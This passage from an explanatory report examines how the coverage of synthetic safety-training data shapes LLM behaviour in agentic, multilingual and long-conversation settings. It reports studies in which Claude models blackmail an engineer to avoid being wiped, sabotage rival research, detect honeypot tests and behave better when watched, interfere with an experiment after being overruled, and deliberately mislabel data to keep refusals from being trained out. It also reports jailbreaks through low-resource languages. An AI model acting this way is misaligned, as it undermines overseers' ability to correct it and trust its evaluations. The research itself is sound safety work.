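Tests on synthetic histories may therefore overestimate an assistant's knowledge of its users. But the study measures how hard real histories are to interpret, and doesn't compare how real and simulated users change over time. The multi-turn studies don't make this comparison either. Liu and colleagues, for example, stopped every simulated conversation after ten turns. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) notes that assistant models playing users rarely end a conversation on their own, so long conversations may be especially hard to simulate.

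### Effects on a trained assistant

Most of these studies compare text or test scores, but Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how training with simulated users affects an assistant. They trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator, and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a general model playing the user brought no detectable benefit, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 51 percent of the time. When the simulator was a model trained on WildChat users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58 percent of the time.

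A further experiment helps separate the effect of the opening message from that of the rest of the conversation. On a benchmark of real users' tasks, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the original in 55.4 percent of comparisons. Starting each training conversation with a real user's first message raised this to 59.9 percent, and giving the simulator varied personalities instead raised it to 61.3 percent. The assistant trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real messages won 68.4 percent. Real openings closed about a third of the gap between the two simulators, and most of the remainder presumably came from how the simulated users behaved after the first message. A larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, but a larger simulator trained on real messages raised the figure from 68.4 to 75.0 percent.

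These experiments rewarded helpful answers, so they don't show whether more realistic users would also make an assistant safer. The benefit was largest in creative writing and role-play, where success depends on following what the user wants over several messages. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in maths or coding.

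## What happened when safety training left out tool use?

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude models as email agents at a fictional company. In one version the model had instructions to serve American interests, and emails showed that a man named Kyle was about to have it wiped and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time in such tests. These tests are honeypot evaluations, scenarios constructed to give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Anthropic later added scenarios that tempt the model to sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for crimes.

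When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety prompts were chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues write that this had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat, but not for agents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call in the same response.

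### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or a gap in the safety training might have left the model relying on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. On this account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by acting like an AI from science fiction.

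In a shorter version of their post, Kutasov and colleagues describe applying a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training, focused on alignment data, to a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly, then levelled off early in training. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. The result is what one would expect from training that discouraged misbehaviour but rarely covered this kind of situation.

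The evidence against the explanation that the behaviour was a side effect of other training is weaker. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small model further reinforcement learning, and the models' behaviour kept improving. But the training tasks were all aimed at harmlessness, so neither experiment is much evidence of what heavy reinforcement learning on coding or other skills would do. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives some reason not to rule this explanation out. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic examples of tool use made it more likely to leak information and to blackmail, and filtering the harmful actions out of the examples barely helped. But the blackmail rate stayed below 3 percent in every version, so the effect was far too small to explain a rate like Opus 4's.

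An experiment that varied the AI's name supports the fallback explanation more directly. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several versions of a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, changing only the name of the AI in the story. The model behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had one of several randomly chosen names, although it still misbehaved often as Claude. The researchers suggest that under another name, the model partly detaches from the character that safety training shaped.

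If nearly all the safety prompts address the model as Claude, a bank that deploys it as "Penny" is using it in a situation that the training did not include. The experiment shows that some of the safe behaviour depended on the name, but it cannot show what determines the model's behaviour when the name is absent.

To test that, Kutasov and colleagues changed the fallback by training a base model on stories about an AI that acts in accordance with Claude's constitution. A base model wrote the stories, none of which were specifically about blackmail or the other honeypots. The training used 14 million tokens (word fragments) of these stories, followed by a general set of chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less on the honeypot evaluations than one trained on the same chats without the stories, so the difference must have come from the stories.

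It is still unclear which part of pretraining was responsible. Anthropic said publicly that the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* disputes this and offers two other explanations that fit the same data ("hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about). The model may have drawn on stories of people blackmailing each other and cast itself as the disgruntled employee, in a scenario so contrived that the affair was bound to matter. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about admirable AIs could have outweighed the cause. A commenter replied that the story experiment was useful but inconclusive evidence, because it showed that expectations from pretraining can survive standard post-training.

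Only the second alternative, a drive for power, matters for the question of coverage. A model that imitates a resentful employee is still falling back on pretraining in a situation that safety training left out. A model with a drive for power would have learned it in post-training, and adding the missing situations to safety training would correct the behavior without removing the drive.

### Adding the missing situations

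Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which was to train on scenarios like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, each with an assistant that has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (some 30 million tokens) in which a judge model found that the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypot evaluations from 22 to 15 percent.

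About two thirds of the misbehaviour remained, a poor result given that every transcript showed an assistant doing the right thing in a situation very similar to the test. Selecting transcripts with the company's reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such settings.

The weakness was in the answers. In one transcript, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is competing with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. Most of the AI's answer is about propellers and safety records, and it declines the sabotage in one sentence. Kutasov and colleagues generated new answers with an extra system prompt, which they removed before training. The best version of the prompt instructed the model to acknowledge uncertainty, work openly within the rules, argue against rules it found unjust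 and leave the final decision to humans. The resulting answers focused more on the model's ethical obligations, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent. Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements, so the gain did not come from having more examples. Expanding the improved dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1 percent.

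They then tried data that looked much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" conversations, which came from the six-step pipeline described earlier, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Nobody threatens to replace Claude, and it has no opportunity to act. Yet 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had.

Kutasov and colleagues also removed steps from the pipeline to see which mattered. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrites the answer, the rate was 19 percent, close to the original model's 22 percent.

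| Situations in the training data | Weaker answers | Improved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the test | 15% | About 3% |
| Users asking for advice | 19% | About 1% |

Switching the kind of situation changed the rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, while improving the answers changed it by 12 to 18. The comparison is rough because the test-like sets were about ten times as large and the researchers improved the two kinds of answer in different ways. Even the weaker advice answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. But the differences between the columns are large enough to show that, in this case, covering the tested situations was neither sufficient nor necessary for good behaviour in them.

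Removing the step in which Claude rewrites the prompts raised the rate only to 2 percent, which was within the margin of error. The prompts may still matter, because this step makes a scenario more realistic after the pipeline has chosen it, and removing it does not test the effect of covering a wider or narrower range of situations. A test of coverage would keep the answers equally good and narrow the situations, for example by training only on advice about copyright disputes. Kutasov and colleagues do not report such a test for the advice data.

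One change to the prompt did help. Training reduced misbehaviour more when the well-behaved answer followed a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing. The answer then showed the model behaving well under pressure to misbehave, which was absent from the original prompt.

The advice data may have covered the relevant reasoning even though it did not cover the situation, which would preserve the coverage explanation. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the data worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. But this stretches the term "coverage" too far. Anyone can check whether a prompt set contains agents with email access, but developers can learn whether it contains the reasoning that a future situation will require only by testing the trained model. By then, they could use "coverage" to explain any result.

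### Tools that the model did not need

Anthropic's harmlessness training for reinforcement learning included a wide range of topics, but most prompts consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, with a brief system prompt or none at all. In the experiment closest to a real test of coverage, Kutasov and colleagues kept the user messages the same but added tool definitions to some of these prompts and gave them longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these system prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful for answering the user's message.

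Models trained on a mixture of the old and new prompts improved faster on the honeypot evaluations than models trained on the old prompts alone. The post's introduction calls the reduction substantial, but the safer reading is in its results section, which describes a small but significant improvement in the rate of progress.

The result is encouraging for developers because the change required neither new requests nor realistic simulations of office work. A model trained on harmful requests only in a plain chat window may learn to associate caution with that setting, and adding a list of unused tools would weaken the association. However, the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Most of the original gap also remained, because a person was still talking to the model in every training conversation and the model never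 had to decide whether to take a harmful action while working alone.

### Changing what the model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues also expanded their work on stories to try to change the model's general expectations. They had Claude write documents like those in pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. These documents discussed the constitution or described AIs that follow it. With a large set of them and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

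These figures are not comparable with the 22 percent above, which averages three evaluations of a model that had been through Anthropic's full training. The 65 percent is for blackmail alone, in an experimental model with much less training. A rate of 19 percent would also be far too high for a product. But the documents helped even though they contain no examples of the model resisting blackmail, and adding more kept helping up to at least 350 million tokens. In terms of coverage bias, they lower the failure rate before safety training, which benefits both covered and uncovered situations.

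Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they described the AI's inner life to show it setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm. Kutasov and colleagues think this psychological content matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

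Documents also taught the contents of the constitution better than chats with the same information. This may be because a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents. If a chat shows the assistant stating something that appears nowhere else in the model's training data, training on that chat may teach the model that assistants make things up.

Small models that started with the documents kept their lead over the baseline throughout reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. But the trained models still answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions about what "you" believe, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model. This resembles the result with the names, in that a model can learn how Claude should behave without fully applying it to itself.

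### How training on the test can hide a gap

Anthropic used the test-like scenarios in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on testing that model, records two deceptive actions in about 52,000 honeypot prompts. Because the prompts were variants of a few core scenarios, this very low failure rate is a precise estimate only for those scenarios.

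The same problem appeared in the experiments on Sonnet 4. Both the advice data and the largest set of test-like scenarios brought the honeypot rate to about 1 percent, so a developer looking only at that score would have thought them equally good. But in an automated assessment of a much broader range of behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while test-like training in general brought no improvement on such assessments. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had never trained on those scenarios.

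Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training risky. Developers could take a high blackmail rate as a sign of a broader weakness, but the training removed that sign and left much of the weakness in place. They still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a single known trick for bypassing safeguards, because the test then covers nearly everything that needs fixing.

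A model may also learn to recognize the test. On 100 synthetic honeypots very similar to its training data, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in more than 80 of them its output mentioned that the situation might be a test. Anthropic then found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to ideas such as "fictional scenario" or "undergoing testing", and suppressed them one at a time. Suppressing some of them raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8 or 9 percent, compared with about 11 percent for the older Sonnet 4. Suppressing randomly chosen patterns caused no misbehaviour.

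Sonnet 4.5 had also improved in ways that did not depend on spotting the test. When Anthropic repeated the procedure on 50 research-sabotage prompts, the rate rose from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4's was over 40 percent. In scenarios about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. The earlier result alone would have implied that most of the apparent improvement was an effect of being tested. The method is also imprecise, because the suppressed patterns may have carried some of the model's ethical reasoning as well as its suspicion.

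Anthropic acknowledged in the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* that awareness of being tested "largely invalidated" the three agentic misalignment scenarios for that model, and it withheld the full results. In a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, the company explained that the suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, so the model had probably recognized them even when it did not mention a test. Kutasov and colleagues later wrote that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. But that score is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5 itself, given its probable awareness of the test.

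Opus 4.5 partly tests whether test-like training caused the suspicion. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 *System Card* (2025), the company removed the honeypot-like prompts and instead used requests from users for whom unethical behaviour would be a convenient solution. An early version of the model mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but by the end of training it did so about as often. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a prompt also taught it to consider that the motive might be a test. Suppressing the relevant patterns in Opus 4.5 raised the blackmail rate only slightly and left the other two honeypot results unchanged. Even so, Anthropic no longer relies on these scenarios as its main evidence about how its agents will behave.

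### Outside the tested scenarios

One developer wrote the constitution, generated the data, trained the models and built the evaluations for all of the training experiments. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results from different base models, and say they cannot fully explain why some of their methods worked. They also acknowledge that the honeypots test specific scenarios and the broader assessment covers a finite set of failures, so a score of zero does not rule out harmful actions elsewhere.

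*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models for such failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the team overrules it. Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and its successor Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done. Another successor, Opus 4.7, interfered in two runs.

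In a second experiment, which involved no agents or tools, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the labeling instructions warned that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time. When the wrong label would instead discourage refusals, it gave that label 3.3 percent of the time.

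These rates do not estimate how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, adjusted some of them while testing Opus 4.5, and chose transcripts about matters on which Claude models have strong views. The failures also differ from blackmail because the models were acting on ethical objections, whereas the original honeypots tempted them to protect themselves or pursue a goal at someone else's expense. Training a model to reason about ethics could make it more careful when it has ethical objections, or more confident in overriding people, and Lynch and colleagues did not test which.

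## When does training carry over to situations it did not include?

Suppose a developer's safety prompts are all in English, but some of the model's users write in Swahili. The developer can add Swahili prompts or try to teach the model well enough in English that it also behaves safely in Swahili. People who favour breadth would add the prompts, because they expect a model to behave well mainly in the kinds of situation it has trained on. People who favour principles expect a model that understands why a response is right to work out the right response in situations it has not trained on.

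### What would settle the disagreement

Breadth reduces coverage bias by shrinking the share of situations left out, and principles reduce it by raising the carry-over. Under the formula, reducing the uncovered share from 4 to 2 percent removes as much bias as raising the carry-over from 0.5 to 0.75. But a developer can add only situations that somebody has thought of, whereas carry-over can also help in the others. Breadth is easier to verify, because anyone can check whether a prompt set includes Swahili, while the developer has to test the model in Swahili to find out whether training carried over.

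If breadth matters most, adding Swahili prompts should improve the model's Swahili responses but do little for other missing situations, such as long conversations. If principles matter most, better explanations should improve behaviour in missing situations even when the prompts stay the same, and adding more kinds of situation should soon stop helping. To test this cleanly, researchers could train four models on equally large sets, one for each combination of narrow or broad prompts and plain or explained answers, and then compare the models in situations that none of the sets included. Published experiments mostly cover only part of this design. For example, Anthropic improved the answers in its work on the Claude 4 blackmail scenarios but did not compare narrow with broad advice prompts.

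The GPT-5 update that sharply reduced inadequate responses about psychosis and mania fits the prediction for breadth. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), failures also fell by 95 percent on a test about emotional reliance on the chatbot, which the update also targeted. In nine text categories unrelated to distress, such as hate and extremism, the median reduction was only about a quarter, and failures rose slightly in one. But the hard test cases probably exaggerate the targeted improvements, and other changes in the update may explain the gains elsewhere.

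### How well one kind of conversation covers another

Breadth may matter a great deal for one behaviour and hardly at all for another. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag conversations for monitoring. Developers train these probes mostly on synthetic conversations.

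Each probe had to recognise one of three concepts: whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, or whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Each concept had several kinds of conversation, with one test set per kind, for a total of 14 test sets and 6,462 conversations. For the high-stakes concept, the kinds were chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and records of tool use. For the instruction concept, each kind was a different way of failing, such as refusing a harmless question or repeating the answer to an earlier question.

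Checkervarty scored the probes by AUROC. If you pick one conversation at random that fits the concept and one that doesn't, this is the probability that the probe gives the higher score to the one that fits. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. To compare how much data each concept needed, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the scores:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after training on n conversations, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k is its steepness. When n equals m, the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half its eventual gain. Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. The median half-gain size was 22 conversations for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction.

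Instruction-following could simply be harder to recognise. To check, Checkervarty trained probes on each of three sets of conversations: the tested kind alone, a mixture of all kinds, and that mixture without the tested kind. The table shows medians from this experiment, which used only generators that had received a description of each kind.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
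| Half-gain size, tested kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain that remained without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC on other kinds, synthetic conversations | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, existing datasets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Each kind was about equally easy to learn on its own. Instruction needed more data because training on one of its kinds helped little with the others, so most of a mixed set contributed little to any particular test. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer accounts for 79 percent of the difference in data needs between instruction and the other concepts, or 66 percent on conversations from existing datasets.

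The last two rows report what Checkervarty calls the transfer AUROC, the score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others from the same source. It was lower on the existing datasets for every concept, and for instruction it was not far above chance. For high-stakes, these datasets supplied more examples of each kind than the generators did, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the drop for that concept. Conversations from one generator may share features that make different kinds look more alike than they are. If so, a developer who measures carry-over only within a synthetic set will overestimate it.

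Training can also carry over in only one direction. A probe trained on needless refusals from the existing datasets performed near chance on the other kinds of ignored instruction, but probes trained on those kinds achieved 85 percent of the possible gain on refusals. How distinct the kinds were in the model's internal activity did not predict carry-over either, because they were about equally distinct under all three concepts.

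Checkervarty offers a rule for planning how much to generate. If a concept has K kinds of conversation and T is its transfer AUROC, a mixed set needs to be about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as large as a set of the tested kind alone. For instruction, with six kinds and a T of 0.59, this gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. With the more flattering T of 0.80 from synthetic conversations, it gives 3.0, while the measured median was 6.3. More synthetic data also has limits. On the existing datasets, training on the tested kind brought probes almost to a perfect score, but on synthetic conversations of the same kind they levelled off at around 0.84 for instruction.

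These results are only suggestive for training whole models. A probe sorts conversations and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas safety training changes how the model behaves and can draw on much more of what the model has already learned. The study covered only three concepts, so it can't show which safety behaviours resemble "high-stakes" and which resemble "instruction".

### Identical examples, different lessons

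In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the case for principles on whole models by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model reads synthetic documents about a specification, which is a written account of how it should behave.

In one simple experiment, researchers wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. The copy trained on the affordability documents later favoured affordable options in art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the fine-tuning data was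 identical, only the documents can explain the difference.

They then tried the method on agentic misalignment, using email-agent honeypots like those in which Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail. The fine-tuning conversations were all single exchanges in a chat. Together, the documents and the fine-tuning reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included the assistant's reasoning, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent.

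The training carried over well to a setting that the fine-tuning conversations had left out. But the specification discussed why fear of termination can distort a model's judgement, so the documents had covered the motive behind the misbehaviour. The result is weaker evidence about failures that the specification doesn't discuss.

More fine-tuning data also helped. Li and colleagues increased it from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations, and with the largest datasets, Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour fell to almost zero without the documents, provided the answers included reasoning. Generating more prompts by the same method can therefore apparently strengthen the carry-over to situations that the prompts still leave out. This part of the study used a single training run at each size.

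Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules, a choice they connect with some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. They started with five rules, then either explained the values behind them or expanded them into many subrules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations worked better against one error, in which the model reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules. The comparison supports both positions, although subrules broaden the specification but not necessarily the range of situations in fine-tuning.

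### Other languages

Most evidence on whether training carries over to other languages, long conversations and tool use comes from finished models whose training data outsiders can't inspect. If a model is as safe in Swahili as in English, the English training may have carried over, or the developer may have added Swahili prompts. A large gap in safety between the two languages is easier to interpret, because whatever the developer did was not enough.

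Early safeguards were much weaker in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating unsafe requests into such languages raised their success rate against a widely used model's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, even when users had no hostile aim.

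The average gap has since narrowed considerably. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated a multilingual test called MultiJail with 13 newer models and collected 81,900 responses in ten languages. The models gave unsafe responses 24.5 percent of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2 percent of the time in high-resource languages, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was no more than half a percentage point for the four OpenAI and Anthropic models, 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

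Failure rates can be equal across languages and still be high. A model that fails 22 percent of the time in every language gives users many unsafe responses.

The same small Llama model also did worse outside English in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). It gave unsafe responses to none of the 75 English prompts and to 35 of their 375 translations (9.3 percent). With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could still be almost 4 percent. A program translated the prompts and a small classifier graded the responses, so some of the apparent failures may be translation or grading errors.

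Translated prompts also leave out requests that would arise only in another country. For their main study, Lee and colleagues had native speakers translate harmful requests into Korean and, in some versions, replace American institutions and places with Korean ones. The average severity-weighted harm score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 10.2 points lower in Korean than in English. Moving the scenario from the United States to Korea lowered the score by about 4.5 points.

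Safety training may have carried over to Korean less completely than this result suggests. The original requests used deceptive framing to get past safeguards. When Lee and colleagues removed this framing and asked directly, the safety advantage in Korean became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Some of the advantage therefore seems to have arisen because the deceptive framing worked less well in Korean. The Korean responses were also about half as long, which left less room for harmful detail.

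A model can behave similarly in two languages for different internal reasons. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with harm in English. The evidence is correlational, but it gives developers a reason to test each language even when the first few results look good.

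### Longer conversations

Anthropic tests how its models respond to users at risk of suicide or self-harm, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The table shows how often two versions of Claude Opus responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Scenarios with several messages | 56% | 86% |
| Real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 91% |

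The tests use different cases and standards, so the difference between their scores does not measure carry-over. Comparing the two models on each test is more informative. The newer one improved by 1.4 points on single messages and by 30 points in longer scenarios. A developer who tested only single messages would have missed nearly all of that progress, and earlier would have missed the problem. In testing Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic found somewhat more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than in recent models, but about the same performance as Mythos 5 over several messages.

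A model that first responds safely can respond unsafely after a single follow-up. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe responses rose from 26.4 percent in the first reply to 63.0 percent in the second, then fell to 53.1 percent in the third. Where the first reply had been safe, the second was unsafe 79.9 percent of the time when users compared themselves with other people, and 21.5 percent of the time when they asked about pharmacies or obtaining a drug. A developer who adds two-message conversations to a prompt set could therefore still leave out the follow-ups that most often lead to unsafe replies.

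Training may carry over less well after a model is trained further for a specialised use. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the third, and models specialised for medicine fell below 4.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed much longer exchanges. They gave three open models two harmful requests, with another copy of the same model playing a user who never gave up. Between 85 and 100 percent of the first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61 percent of the sixth replies and 15 to 44 percent of the 51st.

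The model's earlier concessions, as well as the length of the conversation, may have affected its later replies, because the conversations continued after the first unsafe reply. Salmani and Lewis note that the simulated user's messages generally looked less harmful as the conversations went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This is consistent with an effect of the conversation history, although a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim. Few real users would press a dangerous request 50 times, so these rates describe a rare situation and not long conversations in general.

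Other results show that safe behavior can persist over many messages. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested how often tool-using agents that had refused a dangerous request later carried it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10 percent or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, but 47 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 percent for Mistral Large 3. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found that a mental-health safety system did not perform significantly worse in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in those of up to ten, though this tested a system built around a model, not the model's own training.

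*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents were safer after 20 warm-up turns than at the start of a session. Filling the history with refusals of harmful requests made them safer still on most of the tests, but also less useful. So a prompt set needs to vary both the number and the content of earlier messages.

### From chat to tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups to compare models' written responses with their actions. Each group presented the same request in a plain chat and with tools available, such as tools for transferring money or changing a student's grade. Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe.

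When given tools, five open models made unsafe tool calls for between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, partly because it called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests in the tool setting also mentioned the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the setting.

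Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with a safety reminder lowered the rate from 37 to 11 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B. These models could evidently avoid many of the unsafe calls but did not do so without the reminder, which suggests that training sometimes fails to carry over because a model does not apply a lesson it has learned. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was still 39 percent with the reminder.

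*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that frontier models' refusals in text did not always carry over when the models controlled a robot. However, each task had only one wording, and the samples were small.

None of these comparisons controlled the models' safety training, but Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did in a small experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They fine-tuned seven open models on examples that did not involve tools: 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. They then gave each model new harmful requests and a tool for fetching a web page that would help with them.

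The training reduced the rate of harmful tool calls in three models, from starting rates of 70 to 90 percent. Mistral Nemo's rate fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes 3's by 54.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 19.6. All three still used the tool for at least 94 percent of harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using it. This is direct evidence that refusals learned in chat can carry over to tool use, although each model still fetched the page for more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

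The results for the other four models were inconclusive. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones, and Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, so their results can't show that the training carried over.

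## How can coverage be checked against real conversations?

Once the pharmacy's assistant has customers, its developer can compare the 10,000 synthetic prompts with real conversations to find situations the prompts are missing. The developer can also replay the same conversations with a new model to see how it behaves, whether or not the training prompts included anything similar.

### Comparing shares and finding empty cells

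Comparing synthetic prompts with real conversations requires one set of labels for both. If the labels come from the topic list used to generate the synthetic prompts, every synthetic prompt will fit one of them, and real messages about anything else will end up under "other". Kucia and Gawlik avoided this in their study of student questions by building the categories from the real questions and fixing them before labelling the generated ones.

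Suppose the pharmacy's developer does the same with 2,000 real conversations, giving each one the first label in the table that fits.

| Situation | Real conversations | Synthetic prompts | Real share ÷ synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible overdose | 16 (0.8%) | 10 (0.1%) | 8 |
| Written in Spanish | 200 (10%) | 0 | Undefined |
| Orders and deliveries | 640 (32%) | 0 | Undefined |
| Combining medicines | 240 (12%) | 1,390 (13.9%) | 0.86 |
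| Taking one medicine | 900 (45%) | 8,600 (86%) | 0.52 |
| None of these | 4 (0.2%) | 0 | Undefined |

Weighting can correct the rows that have a ratio, but the empty cells need new prompts. The Spanish gap exists because the instructions asked for English. The instructions didn't rule out questions about deliveries, but none appeared in 10,000 prompts, so the generator probably writes them less than 0.03 percent of the time and a longer run would hardly help.

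The real column also has sampling error. Only 16 of the 2,000 sampled conversations involve overdose, so their true share could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.3 percent. A situation that comes up once in 5,000 conversations has a two-in-three chance of being missing from the sample, in which case the table has no row for it.

A single score for the whole table would also obscure the most important row. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two columns is 0.26 bits, and the shortage of overdose prompts accounts for less than 1 percent of that, so the score would barely change even if the developer fixed the shortage completely.

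Clustering can supply rows that nobody thought of. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 simulators the same goals as the real users in thousands of WildChat conversations about coding and writing. A language model described how each real and simulated user behaved, for example whether they gave background at the start or gradually. An algorithm then sorted all the descriptions together into 500 clusters, each of which served as a row.

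They measured missing behaviour and invented behaviour separately. If P is a cluster's share of real users and Q its share of simulated ones, the score for missing behaviour is

Σ P log(P/Q)

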